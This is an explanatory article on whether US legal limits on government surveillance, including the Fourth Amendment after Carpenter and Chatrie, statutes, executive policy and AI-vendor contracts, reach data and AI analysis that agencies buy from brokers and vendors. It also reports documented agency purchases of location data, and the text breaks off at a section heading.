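# Do restrictions on government use of AI survive when a private company supplies the capability?

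## How a rule can bind an agency but miss its supplier

Many rules limit what United States government agencies may do with personal data and artificial intelligence (AI). These rules are simplest to apply when an agency gathers its own records and its own staff analyse them. But agencies increasingly buy the records or the analysis from companies. Bang and Gallagher reported in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that the Defense Department and other agencies have bought browsing histories and location data from data brokers, companies that collect or buy personal data and resell it. Agencies are also using AI more to analyse what they buy.

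An intermediary is a company that stands between an agency and the data, the AI model or the task. An intermediary that has a contract with the agency is a contractor. A company that the contractor pays to do part of the work is a subcontractor, and it usually has no contract with the agency. A restriction is any rule that limits what an agency may do with data or AI, and it still binds the agency after the purchase. Whether it also applies to what the company did or delivered depends mostly on its wording.

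### Where restrictions come from

American agencies answer to rules from five sources, the highest of which is the Constitution. Its Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, where a search is a government intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Officials generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A warrant is written permission from a judge or magistrate who has no part in the investigation. The judge may grant it only on probable cause, meaning good factual grounds to expect the search to find such evidence, and it must specify exactly what officers may search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to phone-location records held by companies.

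Congress adds its own limits through statutes such as the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs companies that carry and store people's messages. One section, in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), bars companies that offer an electronic communication service to the public from divulging the contents of stored messages to anyone, with listed exceptions. A companion section, in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out when a governmental entity "may require the disclosure" of those contents.

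Executive policy consists of instructions from the top of the executive branch to the agencies below. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. An agency that cannot reduce a system's risks enough must stop using it. A later administration can withdraw such a memorandum without asking Congress, and this one replaced a memorandum from the year before.

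San Francisco's 2019 surveillance ordinance bars city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using face recognition on city-issued software or devices. The ban also covers information obtained from face recognition, with some exceptions.

Finally, a contract can restrict an agency because the agency agreed to its terms. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models available) to the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the terms rule out intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance by means of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Unlike most of the examples here, this clause explicitly covers bought data. But it limits only the use of OpenAI's system, so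 as far as this clause goes, the department could still buy the data and analyse it with something else.

### Where the company stands

The most familiar intermediary is the data broker, which sells an agency records, or access to them, for the agency's own analysts to interpret. The US government calls this material commercially available information. The Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* defines it as data of a type that companies customarily sell, lease or license to the public or to non-governmental buyers. The definition also includes data that a company voluntarily supplies only to the government. It excludes anything an agency obtained by court order or other compulsion, so records with identical contents can fall into different legal categories depending on how the agency got them.

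Other companies sell analysis as a service, in which the vendor keeps the data, runs the model and sends the agency only a result, such as a name, a score or a ranked list. In intermediate arrangements, the agency runs its own searches in a database that stays on the vendor's machines. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires every intelligence agency choosing how to get sensitive data to consider whether the vendor could see or reuse its search terms. The requirement concerns the agency's secrecy, but the vendor's access also matters for oversight, because the vendor may hold the record of what the agency wanted to know.

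A company may also perform a public function, meaning work that people would otherwise expect the state to do. The United States has long relied on government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including defense research laboratories. The company runs the facility's daily operations rather than supplying a dataset or a report, and its employees make choices that civil servants would otherwise make.

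AI supply chains often include one more company. A reseller may offer an agency access to a model that somebody else developed, or an integrator may build that model into a larger system and sell the system. The developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model, can then bind the agency only through the reseller's or integrator's contract. The developer may never have dealt with the agency and may know little about its purposes.

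A vendor that sells finished lists may buy its records from a broker and its model from a developer. A single order from an agency then involves three companies, though the agency has a contract only with the vendor.

### What a rule attaches to

A restriction may apply to an actor, an act, a kind of information, a tool or a purpose, and many rules combine two or more of these. The drafter's choice among them largely determines whether the rule covers a purchase.

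The Stored Communications Act places its duties on providers of communication and remote computing services. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text, *Title 18, §2702*, providers may share customer records other than the contents of messages with anyone outside government. A provider can therefore pass such records to a data broker, which can sell them to an agency because it offers the public no communication service and so falls outside the Act. Records collected by a weather or fitness app may never have been held by a covered provider. Bowman and Dwyer (2026), in slides on the website of California's privacy agency, call this the data broker loophole and say that it lets police bypass both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

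According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, agencies hold that the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement applies when they compel a company to produce location records, but not when they buy them. The Supreme Court gave this position some support in *Chatrie* when it wrote that police intrude when they "demand the information", though elsewhere in the opinion it used the broader words "gained access". Tech Policy Press' *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* illustrates the difference with a phone company, which the government cannot compel to hand over years of someone's movements without legal process, and a company that collected the same movements from a step-counting app, which can sell them to the government. Amodei (2026) also treated such purchases as legal under current law in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of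 War*. He wrote the statement during a dispute over contractual limits between the Pentagon and his company, the AI developer Anthropic.

A rule about a kind of information should hold up better, because the fact that someone attended a rally is equally revealing whether an official demanded it or bought it. The intelligence agencies' framework partly works this way. It sets extra requirements for "Sensitive CAI" (CAI is short for commercially available information). A dataset qualifies if the agency obtained it through a commercial transaction and knows or reasonably expects that it contains either a substantial volume of data identifying Americans or more than a trivial amount of especially revealing data. The revealing kind includes political opinions, religious beliefs, medical information and activities that show people exercising their rights, such as "peaceable assembly". Buying such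 data therefore triggers the rule instead of avoiding it. The rule does not ban the purchase, but the agency must analyse the need, the legal authority and the privacy risks, and it needs written approval from its head or a senior delegate.

Whether a rule about a tool applies can depend on who has the tool. If San Francisco had banned only face recognition on city-issued devices, a department could have sent a photograph to a company and received a name. To prevent this, the drafters also covered the resulting information. Vought's memorandum also regulates a tool, since it governs AI functions within a system. It does not apply when the AI is a component of a national security system, which is a federal system used for intelligence, military or similar work.

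Of the five, restrictions on purpose carry over best from one supplier to another. The intelligence framework forbids agencies to access, collect or process commercial data in order to disadvantage people for their race or religion, among other traits, or to take adverse action against someone "based solely on" the exercise of constitutional rights. An agency cannot escape that wording by changing supplier. The word "solely" does weaken the rule, because an agency can usually point to some additional reason for what it did. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken OpenAI's terms in a similar way.

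### Four questions to ask of any restriction

A legislature can bind a supplier by regulating the company directly or by using an on-behalf-of clause, which extends a rule from an agency to anyone who does the work for it. Courts also sometimes treat a company's conduct as the government's own, under the doctrine of state action. Whether a rule reaches the supplier can depend on small differences in drafting. Vought's memorandum covers AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of" agencies, but its duties fall on the agencies, and the statutory definition of "agency" that it adopts excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities.

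Courts sometimes have to decide whether a purchase counts as the regulated act, as with the word "search", but drafters can also settle this in advance. San Francisco requires its Board of Supervisors to approve a policy before a department agrees to regularly receive data from surveillance technology from an outside body, although other provisions of the ordinance qualify that rule. The intelligence framework treats a free trial as a purchase if the seller would normally charge, but exempts limited samples that an agency uses only to decide whether to buy.

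Data purchases are harder to oversee than searches under a warrant. A judge sees the warrant application, whereas a purchase leaves only an invoice, which may be vague, and the agency itself may have lost track of what it bought. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, wrote that a panel told the Director of National Intelligence in 2022 that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, of what types, or what they were doing with it. Outsiders know less. Bowman and Dwyer's best estimate of yearly federal spending on broker data is hundreds of millions of dollars, "if not billions", and such a wide range suggests that the records are poor. In November 2026, Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, was still calling on Congress to make federal law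 enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses it.

A person harmed by a breach of the rule may have no way to enforce it. A criminal defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but someone who is put on a list and never charged has no such opportunity and may never learn of the list. Vought's memorandum states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a person harmed by an agency's breach cannot sue on the memorandum itself. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract in response to a breach. That remedy belongs to the company, which would have to detect the breach and then give up a customer.

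### An invented case: the protest list

Suppose a federal agency wants a list of the people who probably attended three particular protests. It has the dates, times and places, but no names. It can get the list in any of three ways.

The agency could compel phone companies to produce records of the phones near each protest. Its analysts would then use the agency's own computers to look for phones that were near all three protests and match them to subscribers.

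The agency could buy location data from a broker. The broker's files, drawn from ordinary phone apps, list times and coordinates for each device under a code, without names. The agency's analysts would pick out the devices present at the protests and trace each one to the address where it stays overnight.

Or the agency could send a vendor the three dates and places and pay for the finished list. The vendor already holds location data from brokers and a large collection of public social media posts, and it runs a frontier AI model licensed from another company. It returns a file of names, each with an estimated probability that the person attended. The agency never possesses the underlying data or operates the model. It also has no direct way to tell a marcher from a reporter or somebody who lives across the street.

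The case is invented, but its parts are plausible. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance*, a California county used purchased location data to track attendance at church services, and the data was precise enough to identify who had visited which building on a church's property. Just Security, writing about language models and purchased data, gives "Who is likely to take part in an ICE protest?" as a question an analyst could now ask such a system (ICE is the federal immigration enforcement agency).

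The case leaves open whether the agency suspects anyone of a crime and what it intends to do with the names, because some restrictions depend on these facts.

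## Buying location data instead of demanding it

Under a June 2026 decision, an American agency conducts a search when it forces a company to hand over phone-location records, however few hours the records cover. Whether it also conducts a search when it buys the same records is unsettled. The answer makes a large difference in the case of the invented protest list, because an agency that suspects nobody of a crime could not get a warrant, but it would not need one if buying the data is not a search.

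### From bank records to phone locations

Under the third-party doctrine, a person usually loses Fourth Amendment protection in information given to a company. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court traced the doctrine to two cases from the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cancelled checks and deposit slips that law enforcement had obtained from his bank. He had given them to the bank voluntarily, its employees saw them in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled on his landline, since dialling gave them to the phone company.

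Mobile phones constantly send their location to companies, so the third-party doctrine seemed to leave location records unprotected too. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine that far. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies had compelled wireless carriers, without a warrant, to produce records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court treated this as a search because location records reveal far more about a person than checks or dialled numbers do. It also reasoned that people do not really "share" these records, since modern life more or less requires a phone and the phone generates them automatically. But the Court held only that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and it left shorter periods undecided.

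*Chatrie* dealt with a much shorter period. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. According to the Supreme Court, camera footage and witnesses showed that he had apparently been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data on the phones inside a set area at a set time. The warrant covered a 150-metre radius around the credit union and went to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first produced data, without names, on 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The officers picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle. The officers then picked three of the nine, and Google identified them by name, including Okello Chatrie.

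On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the police conducted a search when they acquired this data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that two hours can be enough to show who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. A short window also does little to restrain officers when they can choose it afterwards from a record of everyone's movements. The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It sent the case back to the federal appeals court, which must decide whether the warrant was specific enough, and supported by enough evidence, at each of the three steps. That court may also reconsider whether prosecutors can use the evidence anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith, so Chatrie's conviction may well stand.

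Compelling a company to hand over the protest list is therefore a search, even if the agency asks only for the hours of the three marches. Kagan named a protest march among the places where location data allows surveillance. In 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Investigators who relied on those warrants may now find purchased data more attractive.

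### What the justices wrote about getting the data

None of the five opinions in *Chatrie* discusses a purchase, so both sides have to argue from wording that the justices chose for other reasons. Opponents of warrantless buying can point to the Supreme Court's statement that police conduct a search "when they acquire that information", since buying is an ordinary way to acquire something. The majority's closing statement of its holding uses "accesses", a word taken from *Carpenter* that covers a purchase just as easily. The most useful passage for them is on the third-party doctrine, where Kagan rejected the idea that people doing ordinary things on their phones are sharing private information with companies, "which then can be freely passed on to the government". That wording covers a broker selling location records to an agency.

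Defenders of buying can point to the word "demand" in the *Chatrie* opinion's opening summary of the holding, and to the facts of the case. The opinion introduces geofence warrants as orders "compelling a company to hand over data", and *Carpenter* also involved compulsion. Lawyers commonly read a court's general language in light of the case before it. On that reading, "acquire" in *Chatrie* means acquire by legal order, and the Court has not yet considered other ways of getting the data.

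Justice Neil Gorsuch, who gave the Supreme Court its sixth vote, would drop the test based on expectations of privacy and ask whether the government searched something that belonged to Chatrie. He thought the location data belonged to Chatrie because the agreement with Google called it "your" information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch found one search when the government "compelled Google to rummage" through the data and another when it "examined that data for itself". His reasoning about the second search could also apply when a government analyst looks through purchased data. But the person tracked would first have to show that the data was his property, which is harder if he agreed to terms that let a weather app sell it.

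Of the Supreme Court's five opinions, Justice Samuel Alito's dissent is the most favorable to government buyers of location data. He argued that Chatrie "assumed the risk" that Google would disclose his location to others, including the police. He also argued that if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, and the police had asked a proofreader, without compulsion, whether he was at the credit union, Chatrie would have no Fourth Amendment claim. Nothing in the five opinions comes closer to describing a willing supplier, but the example appears only in a dissent. Alito also complained that the majority now requires a warrant whenever police "access any cell-phone location information from a third party". Opponents of data purchases will quote that sentence, though a dissenter's description of the majority's rule is not binding.

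### The case for buying without a warrant

Agency lawyers argue, roughly, that *Carpenter* does not cover data purchases because it concerned records that police forced a company to produce, whereas a broker can refuse to sell. They also argue that police may buy what a shop offers to the public. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an officer did not search a shop by walking in or seize a magazine by paying for it. Finally, they argue that because advertisers and even foreign governments can buy location data, nobody can reasonably expect to keep it from a US agency.

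In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, said that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercially available data "for intelligence purposes" (quoted in Sobel 2024, *End-Running Warrants*). The limit to intelligence purposes matters because the Supreme Court has tied the warrant requirement mainly to searches for evidence of a crime. Even if buying data is a search, an intelligence agency could argue much more easily than a police department that its purchase was reasonable without a warrant.

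Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also argues that the data it buys raises no Fourth Amendment problem because it carries an advertising ID, a code that apps use to recognise a device, instead of a phone number. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) calls this argument spurious. Investigators can often trace such a code to a person, as the analysts in the protest example do. Google's data in *Chatrie* also came without names in the first two rounds, and the majority did not treat that as a reason to find that no search had occurred.

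In the *Yale Law and Policy Review*, Sobel defends government purchases of location data, although he thinks people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in data that is for sale. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and he concludes, with some regret, that a purchase is not a government search. He relies partly on cases in which a private person searched something and willingly gave the police what he had found. The police need no warrant in such cases as long as they learn no more than the private person already had. Sobel argues that brokers process their data thoroughly before selling it and sell it willingly, so an agency that buys it does not go beyond a search that has already happened.

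This depends on what brokers look at. Tokson (2024) writes in *Government Purchases of Private Data* that companies holding such records almost never examine an individual user's information unless the police ask them to. If that is right, a broker that has cleaned and packaged a billion coordinates has not learned that a particular woman went to a particular march, and the agency's analyst would be the first person to find out. Sobel responds that the Supreme Court has let the police combine privately found material with what they already know, but the cases he relies on involved a parcel and some films that somebody had already opened.

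Sobel also argues, less convincingly, that the government does not act as a government when it merely takes part in a market. He draws this principle from disputes about whether the US Olympic Committee and a school athletics association counted as the government when they made commercial decisions. The FBI and police departments are clearly part of the government, even when they buy data, so the question is whether the purchase amounts to a search.

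Legal scholar Orin Kerr defends purchases on another ground in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021). By Sobel's account, Kerr assumes for the sake of argument that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their location records, then compares the records to a shared house. One housemate can let the police in, even if the other is away and would have objected. In Kerr's view, the company and its user similarly have common authority over the records, so the company can consent to a search by selling them. He cites two appeals court decisions that let employers give investigators emails or files that employees had kept on work systems.

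Under an exception to the housemate rule, the police must stay out if the second housemate is standing at the door and refuses. The exception fits the data market badly because nobody tells a phone user about the sale, so he never has a chance to refuse.

### Whether a broker can sell someone else's privacy

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks Kerr has picked the wrong kind of property. He says a company and its user are more like a landlord and a tenant. The landlord owns the flat, but the Supreme Court held in 1961 that he cannot consent to a police search of it, because the privacy inside belongs to the tenant. Tokson argues that an app company may likewise own its records, but only the user has a privacy interest in where they have been, so only the user can give it up. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes a March 2026 radio interview in which Laperruque made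 a similar comparison, to police who have no warrant to search a home and pay the landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key.

Sobel also rejects Kerr's theory, but for a different reason. Sobel argues that housemates choose each other and so accept the risk that one of them will open the door, whereas under *Carpenter* people do not accept such risks simply by using a phone. *Chatrie* strengthened this reply, because the Supreme Court described Location History as information that users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores it, and refused to find that they had assumed the risk of disclosure. Kerr's defenders could answer that Location History was a kind of diary that users consulted and edited, while nobody consults the coordinates that a flashlight app has sent to a broker. But the Court protected the cell-tower records in *Carpenter* even though most people had never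 heard of them either.

The same reasoning limits how much agencies can rely on *Macon*. The defendant in that case had sold the magazine to the officer, so he could hardly complain that the purchase invaded his privacy. A person who objects to an agency buying their location data took no part in the sale.

Tokson imagines that Venntel, a broker that has sold location data to ICE, starts selling agents heat scans of houses. Police need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a home themselves, and Tokson argues that they must also need one to buy the scan, because otherwise any agency could evade the Constitution by paying a company. He cites a line of cases on such evasion, including a 1927 decision in which the Supreme Court warned against violations of the Constitution "by circuitous and indirect methods".

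The example is persuasive for scans that someone makes for the police, but less so for data that apps had already gathered for advertisers. Tokson suspects that agencies are deliberately evading *Carpenter*, and he notes that ICE bought Venntel licences in August 2018, a few weeks after the decision. But he also reports that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began using Venntel in 2017, so *Carpenter* cannot explain all of the buying. His argument depends less on motive than on the result, which is that the agency learns the same facts about the same people without involving a judge.

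### Consent in the app's terms

Agencies can also argue that the people they track consented. Tokson reports that IRS officials thought *Carpenter* did not protect app data, because users had disclosed it voluntarily. The Treasury inspector general who described this view in 2021 doubted it. Tokson's evidence suggests that most users do not knowingly agree. The Weather Channel's app told people they would "get personalized local weather reports" if they shared their location, on a screen that did not mention that the company would sell the data. In a study of 4,866 people buying software online, seven opened the user agreement, and about half of them closed it within about a minute.

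Lower courts have sometimes held that terms of service can waive a user's rights. Sobel reads those decisions as requiring a specific warning that the government may get the data. In one case, T-Mobile had stated in its terms that it might disclose account information in response to a government request that helped protect its property, and the FBI was investigating robberies of T-Mobile's shops. A clause about "trusted third parties" does not specifically warn users that the government may get their data.

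The majority in *Chatrie* was just as sceptical that users had consented. Users had to switch Location History on, but the Supreme Court noted that Google's prompt did not tell them how often or how precisely Google would record their position, or how it might give the results to the government. Alito objected that Google did tell users it could share the information with law enforcement, but the majority was not persuaded. The consent argument is now the weakest part of the agencies' case, although the question would be harder if an app said on its opening screen that it sold location data to the police.

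### Data that only governments can buy

The claim that anybody could buy the data is wrong for some products. Venntel markets its tracking service to the public sector, according to Tokson. Babel Street has said that it sells a rival product, Locate X, only to federal agencies that do law enforcement or national security work. Fog Reveal, a cheaper tool popular with local police, costs at least $7,500 a year and is open only to authorised users. Advertisers mostly buy different data, in large blocks without names. The official label "commercially available information" does not support the claim either, because the intelligence agencies' definition includes data that a company supplies only to the government.

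Private buyers can sometimes track individuals too. Tokson mentions a Catholic group that spent millions of dollars on dating app data to expose gay priests. He treats this as a rare exception, which seems right given the money and labour involved.

Exclusive sales weaken the argument from availability but not Sobel's main point, because a company can willingly sell to only one kind of customer. They may still weaken his position indirectly, because a vendor that works only for the police and helps them identify suspects can be treated by courts as an arm of the state.

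### Whether a market lowers the expectation of privacy

If anyone really could buy the data, the closest precedent would be *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the thermal camera case behind Tokson's example. As Tokson points out, the public could already buy or rent such cameras, yet the Supreme Court held that using one on a house was a search, at least while the devices were not "in general public use". The year before, it had held that an officer searched a bus passenger's bag by squeezing it, although other passengers might have handled the same bag. Both decisions depended on whether people commonly did the same thing, not just on whether a private person could.

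Sobel agrees that location data passes this test for now, because brokers sell to institutions at prices few individuals could pay. But he warns that a single retailer could change that. One company bought access to Clearview AI, a face recognition service meant for institutions, and resold single searches to individuals at an affordable price. If a company did the same with location data, the constitutional protection might shrink without any decision by a court or legislature. The *Kyllo* dissenters complained that the majority had given no hint of how much use counts as general use, and the Court has not clarified this since.

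*Chatrie* may support protecting purchased data, because the majority asked how much the data reveals and whether the user had actually meant a company to look at it or use it, not whether other people could get it. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that, on those questions, data an app has quietly sent to a broker deserves at least as much protection as Location History, and that it makes little sense for protection to depend entirely on whether the government paid. That is a fair reading of the opinion's reasoning, but the Court has not adopted it.

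### Why there is so little case law

Sobel, writing before *Chatrie*, found that no court had directly addressed whether a purchase can itself be a search, and *Chatrie* did not address it either. The closest case is *Cooper v. Hutcheson* (2020), from a federal trial court in Missouri. A county sheriff's department had paid Securus, a telecommunications company, to locate mobile phones by pinging them. People the department had tracked then sued. Tokson presents the case as the first federal decision to find a Fourth Amendment violation in a purchase of location data. That somewhat overstates the decision, because the judge was deciding whether to dismiss the claim against Securus and so had to assume the allegations were true. Sobel adds that the department used the service to gather new locations, whereas a broker's customer buys records that already exist.

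The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, whose lawyers litigated *Chatrie*, is also cautious about applying the decision to data brokers. In its practice advisory, it tells defence counsel that tracking by licence plate readers can now be strongly challenged. It mentions brokers only at the end of its list, where it says the ruling could help limit access to their data.

Secrecy explains much of the shortage of rulings, because a defendant who does not know about purchased location data cannot ask a judge to exclude it. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, blames the extraordinary steps that agencies take to keep their purchases out of court papers. Some vendors require this secrecy. Babel Street's contract forbids agencies to use Locate X data as evidence or even to mention it in legal proceedings. Tokson describes a 2018 case in which ICE noticed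 from Venntel's data that phones were crossing the Mexican border at a closed fried-chicken restaurant in San Luis, Arizona, which suggested a tunnel. ICE told the local police, who pulled over the restaurant's owner and found drugs. The police records attributed the stop to an equipment violation and left out the phone tracking.

Missouri highway patrol officers investigating the murder of a snake breeder used Fog Reveal to reconstruct a month of one phone's movements. The phone belonged to the family's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing and had no trial at which she could challenge the search.

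In July 2026, Laperruque and Ringrose wrote that *Chatrie* had laid a foundation for ending warrantless purchases but that the courts were unlikely to end them soon. A challenger would have to discover a purchase and then litigate for years, as Chatrie has over a warrant from 2019. They thought Congress could act faster by passing a bill such as the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act.

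## What agencies buy, and the rules written for purchases

No court has decided whether buying location data is a search, so the limits on federal agencies that buy it come mostly from the executive branch's own rules. Congress has debated a ban for several years without passing one, though Montana has enacted one for its state and local government. All of these rules mention purchases, which older law seldom does. The executive branch's rules leave most decisions to the agency that wants the data.

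### From a phone app to an agency

Location data reaches the market in two main ways. A data company may pay a developer to put the company's code in an app, and the code then sends the company the phone's coordinates and advertising ID. Or the app may auction its advertising space. Before an ad appears, an exchange sends many potential bidders a description of the space, often including the phone's advertising ID and location. Bidders can keep those details even if they lose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in 2024 that a broker called Mobilewalla had gathered data this way on a large scale. In 2020, Mobilewalla had published an analysis of the likely race of people whose phones were at the George Floyd protests.

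Larger brokers then combine data from many apps. According to the FTC, Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Its subsidiary Venntel sells to government. *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data* (Venkatesh and Yu, 2026) describes how other companies "enrich" the coordinates by attaching personal details to each advertising ID. Venkatesh and Yu work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued the Department of Homeland Security for records of its purchases. Those records include a sales pitch from Gravy to ICE with the line "What you do and where you do it defines who you are".

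The last company in the chain often sells a search tool instead of files. With Venntel's "geofence" feature, investigators can draw a line around an area and identify every device inside it. That is roughly what the police in *Chatrie* needed a warrant to get from Google. The data may have passed through several companies before an agency uses it, and the phone's owner has probably dealt only with the app, so the agency will struggle to check what the owner agreed to.

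### What agencies have bought

The fullest records concern Homeland Security, because of the ACLU's lawsuit. Venkatesh and Yu report that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) signed contracts with Venntel in 2019 and 2020 worth more than $2 million in total. The department's documents also show a 2020 renewal with Babel Street for nearly $3 million and a twelve-month Secret Service contract, signed with the same company in 2019, for over $600,000. CBP followed phones to "locations of law enforcement interest". Secret Service staff discussed picking out phones near popular border crossings and looking up where each had been in the preceding months.

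Agencies also buy personal data other than location. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, describes on its website a multi-year agreement that gives Homeland Security and ICE access to CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product that gathers personal information on millions of Americans into one searchable service.

The military buys on a larger scale but has published less about its purchases. Just Security collects the press reports on them. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches have reportedly paid for a database of global internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes browsing histories or the contents of messages.

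In a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed that the agency's purchases include records of internet traffic between computers inside the United States, without the contents. He said the agency does not buy location data from phones known to be in the country. The traffic records can still reveal a person's associations and beliefs, according to *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

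In March 2023, then FBI Director Christopher Wray told senators that the bureau no longer bought location data derived from internet advertising, though it had once done so for a national security pilot project. His answer covered only that kind of data.

The Intercept (2025) obtained documents on a planned online portal through which all 18 US intelligence agencies could buy commercial data faster and at the "best price". One document suggests that agencies with no direct connection to intelligence or defense would use it too. The portal could stop agencies from paying twice for the same data and would create a central record of purchases. But it would also reduce cost and inconvenience, which have been among the few practical limits on this market.

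### The 2023 audit at Homeland Security

Homeland Security's policies and a 2002 federal statute already require an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it buys new technology that handles personal data. The assessment is a written analysis of what the system collects, why, and how the agency will protect the data.

In September 2023, the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had all bought and used phone-location data without the required assessments, a finding the Brennan Center also cites. The auditors blamed weak controls in the three agencies and a departmental privacy office that had not enforced its own policies. They also found that one employee had used the data to track coworkers.

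Staff had anticipated the problem. In the records that Venkatesh and Yu describe, Homeland Security's privacy officer wrote that CBP should address how its analysts link advertising IDs to named people and how long it keeps the results. Secret Service personnel warned that one of the tools might contain information that directly identified people. The purchases went ahead anyway because the offices that raised the concerns did not control purchasing.

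The auditors recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved assessment. ICE refused, but in 2024 the department announced that it was ending its contracts for bulk phone-location data. Because this was the department's own choice, it did not need anyone's permission to start again. ICE later signed up with another vendor, Penlink, and in January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that ICE had bought access to a system for watching the phones in a neighborhood or block and following them from work to home. This is very close to the second way of making the protest list.

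In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Wyden that it kept location data from phones in the United States in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from its lawyers, its compliance office and senior leaders. It had granted permission five times in two and a half years. These are the agency's own figures, but they suggest that an internal rule can hold when several people must approve each search. Homeland Security's main safeguard, by contrast, required only one document, written before the purchase, and the agency did not write it.

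### How the intelligence agencies decide what is sensitive

In January 2022 the Senior Advisory Group of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI Senior Advisory Group, 2022) gave the Director a 90-day report on commercially available information. The panel warned that such data could identify people who attend protests, according to CBS News, and it recommended common standards for buying and using the data. It also found that the intelligence agencies had no formal shared position on how *Carpenter* applied to their purchases, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). ODNI issued common standards in May 2024 in its framework, which included the extra requirements for sensitive data. A revised memorandum has since replaced the original text.

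Those extra requirements depend on two tests that the framework does not define precisely. It sets no number for a "substantial volume" of information identifying Americans, and no minimum period for activities that "over an extended period of time establish a pattern of life". A pattern of life is someone's routine, such as where they sleep, work and worship. Each agency applies both tests to the data it wants to buy, without approval from a judge or outside body.

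Just Security criticises the framework for not listing location data outright as sensitive. The criticism is slightly too strong, because the framework counts a phone's location "over an extended period" as identifying information if other data can connect it to a person. But a short record may fall outside both tests, even though the Supreme Court protected two hours of location data in *Chatrie*. Data on the three protests would probably still qualify as sensitive, because the list of sensitive activities separately includes attending a peaceable assembly.

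The framework covers some arrangements that older rules miss. It applies both when an agency receives a copy of the data and when it buys a licence to view data that stays on the vendor's computers, which the framework calls "access". Agencies must also make reasonable efforts to find out where the data originally came from, which is an appropriate requirement when data has passed through many companies.

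Once an agency has classified data as sensitive, it must assess whether its existing safeguards are enough for the risk and, if not, add at least one enhanced safeguard. The framework's suggestions include audits of searches, a written justification and senior approval before anyone searches for a known American, and the deletion of irrelevant results. The agency decides whether it needs an enhanced safeguard and which to choose. It could require senior approval for every search for an American, as the DIA did in 2021, or just give staff extra training. In an emergency, it can buy the data first and complete the analysis promptly afterwards. Data bought for research and development is exempt if the agency notifies the director's office, has a review board oversee the work and uses the data for nothing else.

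The strongest check on an agency's judgment is a reporting duty. Each agency must report its purchases of sensitive data every year to a team at the director's office. If an agency decides that a dataset is not sensitive but knows that another agency decided the opposite about the same or similar data, it must explain why. This could expose an agency that applies the sensitivity tests too leniently, but only to other officials.

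The director also controls the framework, so a new director could withdraw it as easily as an earlier one issued it. In June 2026 President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing finance official with no intelligence experience, as acting director. The framework was still in use that year. In a memorandum, the U.S. Space Force (2026) told its units to follow it, while calling commercial data a "fundamentally essential" source for answering intelligence questions.

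### Who has to publish anything

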